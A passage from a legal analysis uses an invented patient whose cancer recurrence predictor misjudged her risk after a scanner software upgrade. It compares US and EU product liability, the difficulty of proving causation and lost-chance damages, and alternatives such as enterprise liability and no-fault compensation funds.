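Helen, another invented patient, has a tumour like Ruth's. Her hospital has upgraded the software that turns raw MRI data into images, and the new images are smoother. The recurrence predictor accepts them without a warning and estimates her risk at 8%. The board offers chemotherapy only above 15%, so she doesn't get it, and three years later the cancer returns in her bones.

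The hospital kept the raw data. An expert uses it to rebuild the images with the old settings, and the predictor then gives 21%. The maker's manual lists the scanner as compatible but doesn't mention the image software. Suppose the tool went on sale in 2027, with 510(k) clearance in the United States and a CE mark in the EU.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is the predictor a product? | Uncertain | Yes |
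| What was wrong with it? | It had no check for unfamiliar images, or the manual should have warned about them | It was less safe than people are entitled to expect, given that hospitals upgrade scanners |
| Does approval block the claim? | Probably not | No |
| How does she get the maker's test results? | Pre-trial discovery | A court order, once her claim is plausible |
| What if the hospital was also careless? | In many states, the maker may pay only its share | The maker owes her the full amount, but may recover some from the hospital |

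Helen's case for a defect is fairly strong in both places. In the United States, she can propose a cheap safeguard instead of a better network. The maker will reply that her doctors should have known to retest the tool, and that any warning should have gone to them rather than to her.

In the EU, the maker's best argument is that the hospital's upgrade caused the problem after the sale. Helen can answer that the tool lacked a necessary check from the start, or that the maker should have supplied a safety update. Her claim would be much weaker if the maker had sent an update that rejected the new images and the hospital had failed to install it. She might then have to sue the hospital for negligence.

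Proving that the wrong score led to her relapse is harder. If chemotherapy prevents a third of recurrences, as in the earlier example, then of 100 women with Helen's true risk, 21 would relapse without it and 14 with it. Chemotherapy would have helped seven of the 21 who relapsed, so the chance that it would have prevented Helen's relapse is one in three. She would therefore lose under the usual American rule that causation must be more likely than not.

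The lost-chance damages that many US states allow may not help her, because courts developed them mainly for malpractice claims and may not extend them to products. The European presumptions may not help her either, because they address the complexity of the software and her difficulty is uncertainty about the drug. She still has to show that a causal link is likely, and the maker could use the same arithmetic to rebut any presumption. She might do better in France, where courts can award damages for a lost chance.

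If the drug prevented 60% of recurrences, it would probably have prevented Helen's, and she could win full damages even though the software's mistake would be the same. Ruth doesn't have this problem, because chemotherapy caused her numbness and a correct score would have spared her the drugs. Product liability therefore works better for patients who had needless treatment than for those who missed useful treatment. But patients like Ruth are less likely to discover that the score was wrong.

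### Other ways to compensate patients

The EU's rules are strict in that a patient need not prove carelessness, but the tool must still have been defective. A stricter rule would make the maker pay whenever a wrong output caused harm. The main objection is that this could discourage companies from making tools that make care safer. If radiologists find 75 of 100 cancers alone and 85 with software, the maker could face claims under the stricter rule for the 15 they still miss. Without the software they would miss 25, and nobody would have to pay unless someone had been careless.

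Supporters can reply that the maker would spread the cost across all its customers. If a programme screened 100,000 women and ten of them won €300,000 each, the cost would be €30 per woman. That could easily exceed the price of the software, so the objection is serious for screening. Stricter liability is easier to defend for recurrence scores, because no clinician can catch their errors and the maker is best placed to reduce them.

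Enterprise liability would instead make the hospital liable for all harm from negligent care or faulty tools on its premises, including harm caused by independent doctors. Helen would have one defendant and would not need to know whether the scanner, the predictor or a radiologist was to blame. The hospital chose the tool, upgraded the scanner and can demand an indemnity, none of which Helen could do. These are reasons to hold it liable despite the objection that it can't inspect or repair the model.

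This approach would also help doctors who take the blame for errors they had no time to catch, a worry that Giorgetti and colleagues share with Elish. If the hospital had to pay for those errors, it would have a reason to allow more time. Small hospitals would need insurance or a shared pool, because one large award could be more than they can afford.

A no-fault fund would pay patients without a finding of carelessness or a defect. New Zealand and the Nordic countries already compensate many medical injuries this way, and the United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. The EU Directive allows national funds, preferably financed without public money, for patients who can't recover compensation from anyone liable under it. A levy on each scan analysed by software could finance these funds.

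Critics object that makers and hospitals would take less care if a fund paid for their mistakes. The fund could reduce this problem by reporting repeated errors to regulators and charging more to companies with many claims. It would still have to decide whether the software caused the harm, but it wouldn't have to give an all-or-nothing answer. It could pay Helen a third of her loss because chemotherapy would have had a one-in-three chance of preventing her relapse.
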